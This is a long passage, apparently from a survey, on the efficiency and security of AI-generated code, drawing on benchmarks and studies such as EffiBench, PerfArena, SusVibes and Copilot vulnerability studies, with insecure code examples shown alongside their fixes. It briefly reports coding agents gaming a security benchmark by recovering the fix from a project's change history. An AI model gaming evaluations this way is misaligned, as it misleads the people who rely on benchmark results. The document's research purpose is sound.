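Few studies measure leaks in model-written code, even among those from 2025 and 2026. Nogueira and colleagues have no category for leaks. Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, asked three models to reproduce 212 small changes to open-source C projects and ran a static analyzer on the results. They report a few cases of memory freed twice or used after being freed, but give no count of leaks.

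In one failure they describe, a function in a data-structure library leaked memory on two paths. The human programmer had fixed it by adding a release to each path, but GPT-4o, given the file and a description of the leak, added only the first. The upload function had the same kind of mistake, but a single example from an older model isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

The closest measurements of this problem come from studies that look for missing `close` calls. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that a static analyzer flagged unclosed resources in Java code from several models. In a much smaller and older test, Sikand, Mehra and colleagues asked GitHub Copilot for a Python function that adds a line to the start of each file in a list (*Do Generative AI Tools Ensure Green Code?*, 2024). Five of its eight suggestions handled the files properly.

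Neither result measures how often running programs leak resources. A script that leaves one file open and exits a second later does no harm, but the same omission in a server can stop it in minutes. To measure leaks, researchers would have to run the generated programs repeatedly, including on inputs that cause errors, and count the resources that stay open.

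## Slow and memory-hungry code that still passes its tests

A program can stay within a machine's limits and still do far more work than it needs to. Suppose a user asks a model for a function that checks a list for duplicates. The model might compare every item with every later one:

```python
def has_duplicates(items):
    for i in range(len(items)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(items)):
            if items[i] == items[j]:
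                return True
    return False
```

Or it might use a set, a structure in which looking up an item usually takes about the same time however many items it holds:

```python
def has_duplicates(items):
    seen = set()
    for item in items:
        if item in seen:
            return True
        seen.add(item)
    return False
```

If all n items are different, the first version makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons and the second makes n lookups. With 10 items, the first makes 45 comparisons and the second makes 10 lookups. Both finish in microseconds, so a test of that size won't reveal the difference. With 10,000 items, the first makes 49,995,000 comparisons and takes seconds, while the second makes 10,000 lookups and takes about a millisecond. Doubling the list roughly quadruples the first version's work but only doubles the second's, so their running times are called quadratic,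 or O(n²), and linear, or O(n), respectively.

A long list is not always enough either, because both versions stop almost immediately if the first two items are equal. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of quicksort, a sorting method that can take quadratic time on a reversed list but is much faster on a shuffled list of the same length.

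Models do write code like the first version. Huang, Qing and colleagues (2024), in *EffiBench*, asked GitHub Copilot to merge two sorted lists. Copilot joined them end to end and then ran bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighboring items and takes quadratic time, while GPT-4 merged them in a single pass through both lists.

*TRACE* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini each translated a program for finding greatest common divisors from C++ to Python. On small tests, both translations took about 0.02 seconds. On two numbers above two billion, GPT-4o mini's translation still took 0.02 seconds, but CodeLlama's took 11.20 because it had moved a step outside the main loop that makes the algorithm fast when it is inside.

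### Time, peak memory and total memory

Efficiency benchmarks commonly take three measurements, which *EffiLearner* (2024) defines in plain terms. Execution time is how long the program runs. Peak memory is the most it holds at any moment. Total memory usage is memory summed over time, so a program that holds 100 megabytes for six seconds uses 600 megabyte-seconds. Researchers then divide each value by the reference solution's value. In this example, both programs hold a constant amount of memory throughout:

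| Measure | Reference solution | Generated code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution time | 2 s | 6 s | 3 |
| Peak memory | 50 MB | 100 MB | 2 |
| Total memory usage | 100 MB·s | 600 MB·s | 6 |

If the generated program needed 100 megabytes for only one second and 50 for the other five, its peak ratio would still be 2, but its total would drop to 350 megabyte-seconds, a ratio of 3.5.

A high total for memory use can reflect slowness more than a need for a lot of memory at once. On one EffiBench problem, GPT-3.5's program had 70.62 times the total memory use of the reference solution. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a large two-dimensional table, where the reference kept two short lists. But none of GPT-3.5's correct programs had a peak memory use above 2.05 times that of its reference solution, so most of the 70.62-fold difference must come from running longer.

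Faster code can also use more memory. The set in the second duplicate checker takes up memory that the nested loops don't need, so the slow version would have lower peak memory use.

### Percentiles, eff@k and instruction counts

A ratio depends heavily on which reference solution the researchers chose. Mercury, a benchmark of 256 Python problems from the practice site LeetCode, compares each program with a range of earlier solutions instead. Its score, called Beyond, is usually described as a percentile. Gong and colleagues use this version of the formula:

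Beyond = (slowest − time) / (slowest − fastest) × 100%

A time outside the range is treated as the nearest endpoint. If the earlier solutions took between 1 and 5 seconds, a program that takes 2 seconds scores 75%. This is not a true percentile, because the score would be 75% even if nine tenths of the earlier solutions were faster. The slowest solution also has a large effect on the score. Adding one that takes 21 seconds would raise the same program's score to 95%.

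ENAMEL reuses HumanEval problems and extends pass@k to measure efficiency. Each program gets an efficiency score, which is zero if its answer is wrong. eff@k is the expected best score among k programs. Suppose three programs score 0.9, 0.5 and 0. Then eff@1 is their average, about 0.47. For eff@2, the best scores in the three possible pairs are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, which average about 0.77. If every correct program scored 1, eff@k would equal pass@k.

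EvalPerf counts instructions rather than measuring time, and its input generator increases the input size until the program runs out of time or memory. This would expose the nested loops, but Yang and colleagues point out that it can miss programs that are slow only on inputs arranged in a particular way.

### Results from EffiBench to PerfArena

EffiBench, from early 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. It tested 42 models on 1,000 LeetCode problems, each with a highly rated human solution as the reference, and measured only programs that passed all their tests. GPT-4's programs took on average 3.12 times as long as the reference and used 6.36 times the total memory. In the worst case, a program took 13.89 times as long.

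These figures are suspiciously uniform. Nearly all the models averaged between 2.6 and 3.4 times the reference's running time, although they solved anywhere from 0.4% to 65.4% of the problems. This is partly because weak models solved only easy problems, which leave less room for inefficiency. But ratios on the easiest problems should be close to 1, so a fixed overhead in running the generated programs may also have inflated the figures.

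Qing, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *EffiBench-X*, extended the comparison to Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Ruby and Go. They tested 26 models on 623 competition problems, favoring problems published after October 2023 because the models were less likely to have seen the solutions. Their time score inverts the ratio, dividing the reference's time by the generated program's, so a program that takes twice as long scores 50%. The score is capped at 100% for programs that beat the reference, and a program that fails any test scores zero.

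The best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 62.21%, which Qing and colleagues describe as about 62% of human efficiency. But the zeros for failed programs pull this number down. Dividing each score by the share of problems solved gives the average for correct programs alone:

| Model | Reported time score | pass@1 | Average for correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.2% | 70.4% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.3% | 72.8% | 84% |
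| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.8% | 56.2% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.8% | 79.4% | 60% |

When Qwen3-32B's code worked, it was usually not much slower than the reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most problems, but its working code fell much further behind the reference on speed. The averages cover different sets of problems, so small gaps between models mean little.

Results also varied by language, with DeepSeek-R1's correct programs averaging about 90% in Python but 71% in Java. Where a language had no human solution, Qing and colleagues told the model o3-mini to translate one from another language without changing the algorithm, so some of the "human" references are machine translations.

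TRACE, published in March 2026, tests how well models translate code between C++, Java and Python. Translation is a different skill from writing code from a request, because the model starts with a working program and only has to preserve its efficiency. Gong and colleagues generated stress tests that took on average 8.9 times as long to run as the original tests, and kept 1,000 tasks on which translations differed measurably. They tested 28 models, including Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5.

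Of the correct translations, 23.5% needed more than twice the time or memory of the best one for the same task. Gong and colleagues examined 327 of these inefficient cases by hand. About two thirds used a poorly suited feature of the new language, such as a sorted C++ map where an unordered one would be faster. Another 22% wasted memory or other resources, for example by replacing ordinary integers with objects that can hold numbers of any size. Only 12% involved a worse algorithm or a missed shortcut in the new language, but these were on average 372 times slower than the best translation. The median was only 3.2 times slower, so a few extremely slow cases account for most of that average.

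*PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent results, with measurements completed on November 4, 2026. It gave 13 models the same specifications in seven languages and measured the time, peak memory and energy use of 9,455 correct programs. The tasks were 99 LeetCode problems and 10 heavier programs from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a long-running comparison of programming languages. PerfArena compares two models only on problems that both solved in the same language, so a model that fails a problem is not counted as slow.

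GPT-6 Astra did best overall, though Claude Opus 5.5's speed on the LeetCode problems was not significantly different. On average, the other models' correct programs took 1.14 to 1.61 times as long to run as Astra's on LeetCode and 1.2 to 3.61 times as long on the heavier programs. Peak memory hardly differed between models on the LeetCode problems, perhaps because the language runtime used most of it.

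Even Astra's LeetCode programs took on average 1.73 times as long as the fastest program that any of the 13 models wrote for the same task. PerfArena has no human reference, so this doesn't show how the models compare with expert programmers. Rua and colleagues also chose the LeetCode problems for their large differences between fast and slow solutions, so the gaps would probably be smaller on everyday tasks.

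Very fast programs need checking as well. In one Python task, Claude Opus 5.5's program compiled C code and called it instead, which made the program 64 times faster than the next best. In a task that required building a large tree and counting its parts, four other programs, from two different models, calculated the result by formula. Rua and colleagues removed all five from the speed rankings.

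### Timing noise and inputs that are too small

Timings vary because other processes compete for the machine and its processor changes speed. When Rua and colleagues submitted programs to LeetCode's judge five times each, the longest time was typically 1.26 times the shortest, and in the worst case 8.5 times. With repeated runs on a dedicated machine, they reduced the typical variation to between 1% and 3%.

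Instruction counts vary much less between runs than execution time does. Yang and colleagues report variation of 12% for physical time and 0.03% for instruction counts. *COFFE* (2025) reports even less for instruction counts, 0.003% to 0.005%, and finds correlations of 0.96 to 1.0 between them and execution time. But instruction counts leave out time spent waiting for memory, a disk or a network, and they don't show whether a program shares its work among several processor cores. Kadam found that in about half the cases, techniques for making generated code more efficient shortened execution time without improving instruction counts. Some of those gains may be noise, and others may be real savings that instruction counts don't measure.

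If the 12% is a standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 17%, and two identical programs would appear to differ by more than 10% over half the time. Running each program 30 times and comparing the averages cuts the 17% to about 3%. A benchmark average is less noisy than a single comparison, but close rankings remain doubtful. On the 210 EffiBench problems that all seven commercial models solved, the five GPT versions averaged between 3.05 and 3.10 times the reference. EffiBench timed each program only once, so with 12% noise a gap that small could easily arise by chance.

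Repeating a performance test cannot make up for an input that is too small. Suppose Python takes 20 milliseconds to start, and two algorithms then take 0.01 and 0.03 milliseconds. The second algorithm takes three times as long as the first, but the total measured times differ by only 0.1%.

Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, checked whether existing benchmarks have this problem. They took 1,538 tasks from EffiBench, ENAMEL, EvalPerf and Mercury, each with an ordinary solution and a supposedly faster one. They ran both solutions 30 times on the benchmark's own tests, and the supposedly faster solution was significantly faster in only 94 tasks (6.11%).

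EffiBench supplied 1,000 of the tasks behind that headline figure. For those tasks, the "fast" versions were programs by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and EffiBench itself treats the human solutions as the efficient ones, so it is not surprising that GPT-3.5 rarely beat them. Leaving EffiBench out barely changes the result, though: 38 of the remaining 538 fast versions, or about 7%, were significantly faster. Le and colleagues also counted a version as not faster if it failed tests that the ordinary solution passed.

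To find out why, Le and colleagues inspected 308 of the pairs that showed no significant difference. In 99 of them, the fast version contained no meaningful improvement, and 15 of those were identical to the ordinary solution. The other 209 contained changes that should save time, but the tests didn't show the savings. One ENAMEL task asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The ordinary solution tries every group of three, which takes cubic time, and the fast one takes quadratic time. The longest list in the tests had six numbers, which make only 20 groups of three.

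Le and colleagues then had models write more demanding tests, which revealed a significant difference in about a quarter of the 1,345 tasks they retried. With the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs were significantly faster than the ordinary solutions in 150 of the 1,538 tasks. With the new tests, they were faster in 680 or 698, depending on which model had written the tests. The analysis looked only for improvements, so it did not measure how often Claude's programs were slower.

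A report that generated code is 5% slower than a reference is therefore hard to interpret. The difference may be noise if the code was run only a few times, and it may be much larger on bigger inputs if the test inputs were tiny. The differences in PerfArena are more credible because it chose problems with measurable differences, repeated each timing seven times and treated differences within the noise as ties. A 500-fold slowdown like CodeLlama's is too large to be noise.

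### Optimizing code on request

The benchmarks so far mostly measure how efficient a model's code is when the model is only asked to solve a problem. Speeding up existing code on request is a separate skill. A model could be good at it and still write slow nested loops when nobody mentions speed.

GSO and SWE-fficiency test this second skill on whole software projects. GSO's tasks come from changes developers made to speed up real projects, and the results are tested on realistic workloads. In SWE-fficiency, an agent must make a project's code faster without breaking it. Kadam lists both among the benchmarks that dominate model releases in 2026.

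*PerfCodeBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed results for smaller, self-contained tasks. Each of its 1,854 tasks comes with a slow but correct program and an expert's faster version, in areas such as data processing and GPU programming. The main score is the model's time saving as a share of the expert's. If the original takes 10 seconds, the expert's version 2 and the model's 4, the model saves 6 seconds to the expert's 8 and scores 75%.

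Of the 20 models Jing and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 was the most reliable, producing working code that beat the slow version on 66.72% of all tasks. GPT-5 matched or beat the expert most often, on 61.6% of the tasks where the two could be compared. This second measure can make a model that rarely succeeds look strong. Kimi K2.6 produced working code on only 3.94% of all tasks but matched or beat the expert on 52.13% of its comparable ones. The models fell furthest behind the experts on parallel programs and code for graphics chips. The comparison did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

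## Security weaknesses: the main kinds and how they enter the code

An insecure program can let attackers read data, change it or take over the machine. Most security weaknesses are missing defenses, so it helps to group them by what the missing defense should have done.

### Keeping data apart from instructions

Programs often assemble text and pass it to another program, which treats it as instructions. If part of the text comes from a stranger, the stranger may be able to add instructions, which is called injection. In the log counter, a visitor can change the command that goes to the database. This is SQL injection, named after the database language SQL. In command injection, the text goes to the operating system. In cross-site scripting, it goes to other visitors' browsers, for instance when a website displays a user name that contains a program. The defense is to send the data separately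 from the instructions, as in the log counter's fix, or to mark special characters so that the receiving program treats them as ordinary text.

Unsafe deserialization is closely related. Deserialization rebuilds complex data that a program has saved as text or bytes, and some formats allow the saved data to run code during this process, which is the danger in the `yaml.load` example. According to Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, in Python `json` is safe for data from untrusted sources, `pickle` never is, and YAML files need `safe_load`.

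### Staying inside the permitted area

A program that opens files for users usually has to limit them to files in one folder. In file paths, `..` means "go up one folder", so `/safedir/../private.txt` starts in the permitted folder but refers to a file outside it. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports a user study in which a participant asked an assistant for a function that opens files only inside `/safedir`. The assistant's code checked whether the path started with `/safedir`, which the example path also does, and the participant accepted the code. A sound check first works out where the path leads, following any links to other folders, and then tests whether that location is inside the permitted folder.

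Server-side request forgery is the same problem with web addresses. Suppose a website shows a preview of any page whose address a user submits. The server that fetches the page may be inside a company's network, where it can reach pages that outsiders can't. If a user submits the address of an internal page, the server fetches it and shows it to them. The server should check where an address leads before fetching it, and check again if the page redirects elsewhere.

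Memory errors occur mainly in C and C++, where nothing automatically stops a program from writing past the end of a block of memory it has reserved. The extra data overwrites whatever comes next, which can crash the program or, at worst, let an attacker run code. Programs can also read past the end of a block, use memory they have already released, or follow a pointer that doesn't point to valid memory. C and C++ programmers have to check sizes and positions before each access, whereas Python and Java check positions automatically.

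### Guarding secrets and checking permission

A hard-coded credential is a password or key written into the source code, where anyone who can read the code can copy it. Deleting it later doesn't help much, because the repository keeps old versions of the code. The usual remedy is to replace the exposed credential and have the program load the new one from its environment when it starts.

Weak cryptography means using an outdated method, or using a good one wrongly. Websites should store passwords only as hashes, scrambled versions that are hard to reverse. But if the hash function is fast, someone who steals the database can test billions of guesses. Pearce and colleagues found that Copilot often suggested MD5, a fast function that programmers once considered secure, rather than a deliberately slow one such as `bcrypt`. They suspect that Copilot learned to suggest MD5 from old projects in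 its training data.

Code can expose data simply by displaying a whole social security number where four digits would do. A login page that displays "incorrect username" also exposes data, because it lets a stranger find out who has an account. Showing the same message for a wrong username and a wrong password avoids this.

Access checks have two parts. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization establishes whether that person may make it. A page that lets users change their email address needs both, or one user could change another's. Missing authorization is hard to find from the code alone because the rules about who may do what are part of the whole application's design. Pearce and colleagues left it out of their tests for that reason, and left out server-side request forgery because it involves several interacting components.

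### A command that went through the shell

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, give a real example of the command injection pattern. GitHub Copilot wrote a commit (a saved set of changes) for the open-source project hysteria2 that included this Python code:

```python
subprocess.run(
    "systemctl stop hysteria-iptables.service 2>/dev/null",
    shell=True
)
```

It stops a background service. The setting `shell=True` passes the whole line to the shell, the program that runs typed commands. The shell also interprets special characters. Here `2>/dev/null` discards error messages, and a semicolon would start another command.

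A later commit, also written with Copilot's help, removed `shell=True`. The corrected line that Liu and colleagues print disables the service instead of stopping it, but the same correction applied to the original command gives:

```python
subprocess.run(
    ["systemctl", "stop", "hysteria-iptables.service"],
    stderr=subprocess.DEVNULL
)
```

Python now starts `systemctl` directly and passes each list item to it as a separate argument. No shell parses the text, so a semicolon has no special meaning.

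A functional test would start the service, run the code and check that the service has stopped. Both versions pass, because both give `systemctl` the same instruction. Attackers can't exploit the difference while the command is fixed, but it would matter if a programmer later let users type in the service's name. A name containing a semicolon could then run a second command in the shell version, whereas in the list version `systemctl` would only report that it can't find a service with that name. Tests that use ordinary names would still pass in both versions.

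### A table name inside a query

The other example comes from data-formulator, a Microsoft project. Copilot added a feature for refreshing data, which put a table name supplied by the user straight into a database query. In simplified form, with the user's text in `source_name`, the pattern is:

```python
query = f"SELECT * FROM {source_name}"
```

The log counter's fix does not work here. Databases accept values such as a person's name separately from the command, but generally not the names of tables. A safe version can instead compare the name with a list of tables that this user may read, and then put it in quotation marks so that the database treats all of it as a name:

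```python
if source_name not in allowed_tables:
    raise ValueError("Unknown table")
quoted = '"' + source_name.replace('"', '""') + '"'
query = f"SELECT * FROM {quoted}"
```

Suppose the user may read the tables `sales` and `Q3 sales` but not `payroll`.

| Name in the request | Unsafe version | Safe version |
|---|---|---|
| `sales` | Returns the sales | Returns the sales |
| `slaes` (a typing error) | Error | Error |
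| `Q3 sales` | Error | Returns the sales |
| `payroll` | Returns the payroll | Error |
| `sales, payroll` | Returns both tables | Error |

An ordinary test suite would probably include the first two names, which both versions handle correctly. The third would expose the flaw by accident, as O'Brien would in the log counter. The request for `payroll` involves no injection. It succeeds because the unsafe version has no access check, so quotation marks alone would not have prevented it.

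The flaw stayed in data-formulator for several weeks before the maintainer removed it.

### Insecure patterns and exploitable weaknesses

To exploit a weakness, an attacker has to control some input, get it to the risky operation unchecked, and gain something they could not otherwise get. The hysteria2 line does not meet the first condition because its command contains no input. Liu and colleagues call such code security debt, meaning that it is harmless in its current version but likely to become dangerous if someone changes the code around it. The data-formulator query is much closer to being exploitable because the user supplies the table name. The harm depends on how people run the program. One user of a shared server might read another's data, but the owner of a laptop that holds only their own files would gain nothing by attacking it.

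Studies that rely on static analysis usually count insecure code whether or not anyone could exploit it. Pearce and colleagues say they did not judge whether the weaknesses they found were exploitable. In one of their examples, Copilot converted three random numbers to text and stored each in a 32-character buffer. They marked this as a memory error because a number of that type can need 48 characters. But the random-number function on most systems never returns anything above 2,147,483,647, which takes 18 characters including the end marker. The pattern is worth fixing, but the program can't overflow on those systems.

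### The first measurements

Pearce and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of the security of Copilot's code, two months after its preview release in June 2021. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each, and obtained 1,689 usable programs. They checked most of these with CodeQL and the rest by hand, and found that about 40% were vulnerable.

The largest part of the study covered 18 kinds of weakness from a public list of the 25 most dangerous, with three scenarios for each. Here 44% of the programs were vulnerable, but the results varied widely by kind:

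| Weakness | Programs | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Following a pointer that may lead nowhere | 66 | 88% |
| Command injection | 66 | 83% |
| Poorly protected passwords | 61 | 66% |
| Unsafe file paths | 48 | 60% |
| SQL injection | 57 | 58% |
| Hard-coded credentials | 65 | 35% |
| Writing past the end of memory | 60 | 35% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 68 | 29% |
| Missing authentication | 55 | 29% |
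| Cross-site scripting | 63 | 19% |

With only three scenarios per row, a different choice of scenarios could easily change the order.

Some of the counting rules made the total lower than it might have been. Pearce and colleagues looked only for the weakness each scenario targeted, and they counted a program as safe if Copilot built a dangerous query but stopped before using it. They did not check whether the programs worked.

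They also varied a single database task to see what influenced Copilot. With the standard prompt, 6 of 25 programs were open to SQL injection. When the file already contained another function with a safe query, none of 18 programs were vulnerable, compared with 17 of 18 when that function's query was unsafe. This is unsurprising for a model that writes probable continuations, because one unsafe query makes another more likely. Adding "in a secure manner" to the instructions didn't help, as 10 of 25 programs were vulnerable.

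Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, repeated the Python scenarios with a newer Copilot. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. Hard-coded credentials disappeared, but unsafe deserialization rose from 20 of 68 programs to 35 of 57. They also used a newer version of CodeQL, which may account for part of the difference.

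The products these rates describe have since changed. Although code security improves with models' general capability, Kadam found that the best agents still produced working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark built from real repositories.

### Was Copilot worse than people?

A 40% rate is hard to interpret without a comparable rate for human developers. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, took 153 documented flaws in C and C++ projects. For each one, they deleted the flawed lines and everything after them, then had Copilot continue from there. Copilot repeated the original flaw in 51 cases (33.3%), wrote the developers' later fix in 39 (25.5%) and wrote code that matched neither in 63 (41.2%).

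Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers. But they chose every case because a developer had got it wrong, so the human failure rate was 100% by design. Many other developers given the same 153 files would surely have avoided the flaw too. A fair comparison would also need cases that the original developers got right, where Copilot might have added flaws of its own. Nobody checked whether the 63 unmatched answers were safe, which is another gap.

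Copilot may also have seen some of the fixes during training, since its training data came from public projects like these. The share of cases in which it wrote the fix rose from 15.7% for flaws published in 2017 to 40.6% for those from 2019. Copilot did not always repeat the flaw, but it wrote the flaw more often than the fix.

### Programmers with an assistant

Programmers can reject or correct what a model suggests, so the security of the final code also depends on them. Perry and colleagues gave five security-related tasks to 47 people, most of them students. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, and the other 14 could not. Everyone could search the web.

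On the database task, 36% of the people with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it. On the encryption task, 21% of the assistant group wrote fully secure code, compared with 43% of the others. The assistant group also did worse at signing messages and restricting file access, while the results on a C task were mixed. Yet on every task, the assistant group rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than the others did. Those who trusted the assistant most tended to give insecure answers.

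The samples were small, and the 7% on the database task is one person out of 14. Several differences on single tasks were statistically significant in simple comparisons, but when Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, the assistant's effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The evidence for overconfidence is more consistent than the evidence for worse code.

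Other early studies reached different conclusions about the code's security. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports Sandoval and colleagues' finding that 58 students writing C with an assistant produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without. A later study by Asare and colleagues found that participants wrote more secure code with Copilot on a harder problem, but that Copilot had no effect on security on an easier one.

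Jost and colleagues then ran a larger experiment, asking 159 developers to build the login and link-saving parts of a small website with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. They checked the results for five kinds of weakness. Security did not differ significantly between the groups, but more experienced programmers wrote safer code. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect of the assistant, but may have missed a small one.

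In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professionals did one security task with Copilot and another without it. The tasks were to set up an encrypted connection and to let a program read a user's Gmail account with permission. Copilot helped them write code that worked, but did not make it significantly more secure. All knew that the researchers would assess security, yet only two mentioned it in their prompts, and many did not realize that their code was insecure.

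The newer studies weaken the claim that assistants make people's code less secure, but they support the concern about misplaced confidence. They also suggest that weaknesses get through when the request doesn't mention security, the model writes a common solution, and the programmer sees it work. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 engineers, also found that assistants leave out security constraints unless someone asks for them. Mousavi and colleagues' participants used GPT-4o, which is well behind current models. None of these experiments shows what happens when an agent does most of the programming and a person only reviews it.

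### Risky scenarios and ordinary code

Pearce and colleagues designed each scenario so that a simple working answer could contain the weakness. Most everyday code offers fewer opportunities for such weaknesses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests involve something risky, such as a database query or a file name from an untrusted user. If the model writes insecure code for 40% of those and the other 900 programs are secure, 4% of all the programs are insecure. A team that mostly writes login pages would see a much higher rate from the same model.

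The overall rate of vulnerable code also depends on the mix of weaknesses tested. Pearce and colleagues used three scenarios for each kind of weakness, regardless of how common it is in practice. The rate would have been 19% if they had tested only cross-site scripting and 83% if they had tested only command injection.

For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched public GitHub code in February 2024 for files with comments crediting an AI tool, nearly always ChatGPT. They ran CodeQL on these files, and CodeQL reported at least one weakness with a CWE number in 861 of 7,117 (12.1%). The rate was 16% to 19% for Python files but about 9% for JavaScript.

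This figure is also only a rough estimate. People who credit ChatGPT in a comment may be less experienced than average, and the files can also contain human-written code. CodeQL misses flaws that appear only when a program runs, but some CWE categories cover problems that an attacker may be unable to exploit, such as failing to release a resource, which accounted for about 6% of the findings in ChatGPT's Python code.

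*Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), an earlier study of the same type by Fu and colleagues, found weaknesses in about 30% of its snippets, according to Mousavi and colleagues. The two studies used different samples and analyzers, so the gap between 12% and 30% is weak evidence about the tools that wrote the code. Schreiber and Tippe also had no matching sample of human-written files, so their rate can't show whether using ChatGPT made these projects less secure.

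## Testing coding agents' work with real attacks

Static analysers examine a program's code without running it, so some of the code they flag cannot be exploited. Attacking the running program gives more direct evidence of vulnerabilities. Researchers give a coding agent a request that describes only what the software should do, then run hidden functional and security tests on the finished code.

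For the log counter, the functional tests could be the two checks on the small log. A security test could submit the name `' OR '1'='1` and require the answer 0, since no user has that name. If ana is the first user in the database, three versions of the function would score as follows:

| Version | Functional tests | Security test |
|---|---|---|
| The original | Pass | Fail (returns ana's 2 visits) |
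| One that passes the name separately | Pass | Pass |
| One that always returns 0 | Fail | Pass |

The last version is why recent benchmarks credit a task only if the program passes both the functional and the security tests. The joint score, as used here, is the share of tasks that meet this standard. Dividing it by the functional pass rate gives the share of working programs that are secure, which matters most to a user who accepts any program that works. Published labels differ, and "SecPass" means the joint score in some benchmarks and the pass rate on the security tests alone in others.

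### From short functions to whole projects

CWEval, from January 2025, has 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, each needing about ten lines of code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a CWEval JavaScript test that creates real files, runs the generated program and checks whether the program returns the contents of a file it should not.

BaxBench followed a month later with 392 larger tasks, in which a model writes the server side of a web application from scratch and the testers attack it over HTTP. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote working programs for 62% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded on about half of the correct programs. When Kadam ran both benchmarks on current models in October 2026, the three closed models had joint scores of 73% to 75% on CWEval and 56% to 59% on BaxBench.

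Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, introduced SusVibes, which tests agents on existing projects. Vibe coding means describing a goal in ordinary language and accepting the resulting code with little review. The 186 tasks come from Python projects that average 236,000 lines, and Zhao and colleagues built each one from a real security fix:

1. Find a commit that fixed a known vulnerability and added tests for it.
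2. Go back to the version just before the fix and delete the vulnerable feature.
3. Have an LLM write a request for the missing feature, based on the vulnerable version so that the request does not reveal the fix.
4. Check that the project fails both sets of tests without the feature, passes only the functional tests with the vulnerable version, and passes both with the fixed one.

The tests covered four models in three agent programs. Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent solved the most tasks, 57.0%, but it solved only 11.8% securely, so about a fifth of its working solutions were secure. The agent program also mattered, since the same model solved 5.9% of tasks securely in Claude Code.

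One insecure solution concerned password checking in the web framework Django. If an account has no usable password, the safe version performs a dummy calculation so that a failed login takes about as long as any other. The agent's version returned immediately, so an attacker can find out which usernames exist by timing the responses.

Wu and colleagues found that one of the Django tests in SusVibes checks whether the code calls a particular defensive function instead of attacking the program. Code that prevents the attack in another way could therefore fail the test. However, Zhao and colleagues reviewed all the security tests by hand and revised those that depended too much on the original fix.

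In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) start each agent at the point in a project's history where a human developer introduced a flaw. They began with 4,993 documented flaws in C and C++ projects and ran attacks on successive versions to confirm where 254 of them had entered the code. Further filtering left 105 tasks, all involving memory errors. A solution counts as correct only if it behaves like the developer's own version on every test in the project. It counts as secure if the known attack fails and a static analyser finds no new risks, although about half of the analyser's warnings were false alarms.

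The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced code that was both working and secure on 23.8% of the tasks. Its code worked on 46.7% of them, so about half of its working solutions were secure. As in Asare and colleagues' Copilot study, the tasks were chosen because human developers had failed them, so the result can't be used to tell whether agents write safer code than people.

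### Newer models on SusVibes

In October 2026, Kadam found working but insecure code on 38% to 44% of SusVibes tasks, depending on the model, compared with 45% for Claude 4 Sonnet in the original study. This small difference may understate progress, because a model that solves more tasks also has more opportunities to solve them insecurely.

A leaderboard run by the security company Endor Labs gives a clearer picture. It uses a 200-task version of SusVibes, and Endor Labs added checks for cheating because some agents had recovered the fix from a project's change history. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, reports these results from September:

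| Model (agent program) | Functional tests passed | Joint score | Working solutions that were secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Claude Code) | 87% | 37% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | 82% | 34% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 74% | 32% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 68% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Claude Code) | 60% | 20% | 32% |

Fable 5.1 wrote working but insecure code on about half of the tasks, more than Claude 4 Sonnet did. But a larger share of its working solutions were secure, 43% compared with 21% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

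The highest joint score on the leaderboard rose from 17.3% in March to 24.0% by late April, according to Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. Some of that rise may come from changes to the benchmark, because the entry for GPT-5.4 in Codex also went up, from 17.3% to 21.8%. Endor Labs excludes tasks it considers unfair from the score.

Haynes suggests that something in the problem itself may explain the nearly equal shares for Fable 5.1 and Astra, but two models are limited evidence for that. Each share is based on roughly 150 working solutions, so the margin of error is about eight points. The agents were also told to follow security best practices, so the scores don't measure how secure their code is when nobody mentions security.

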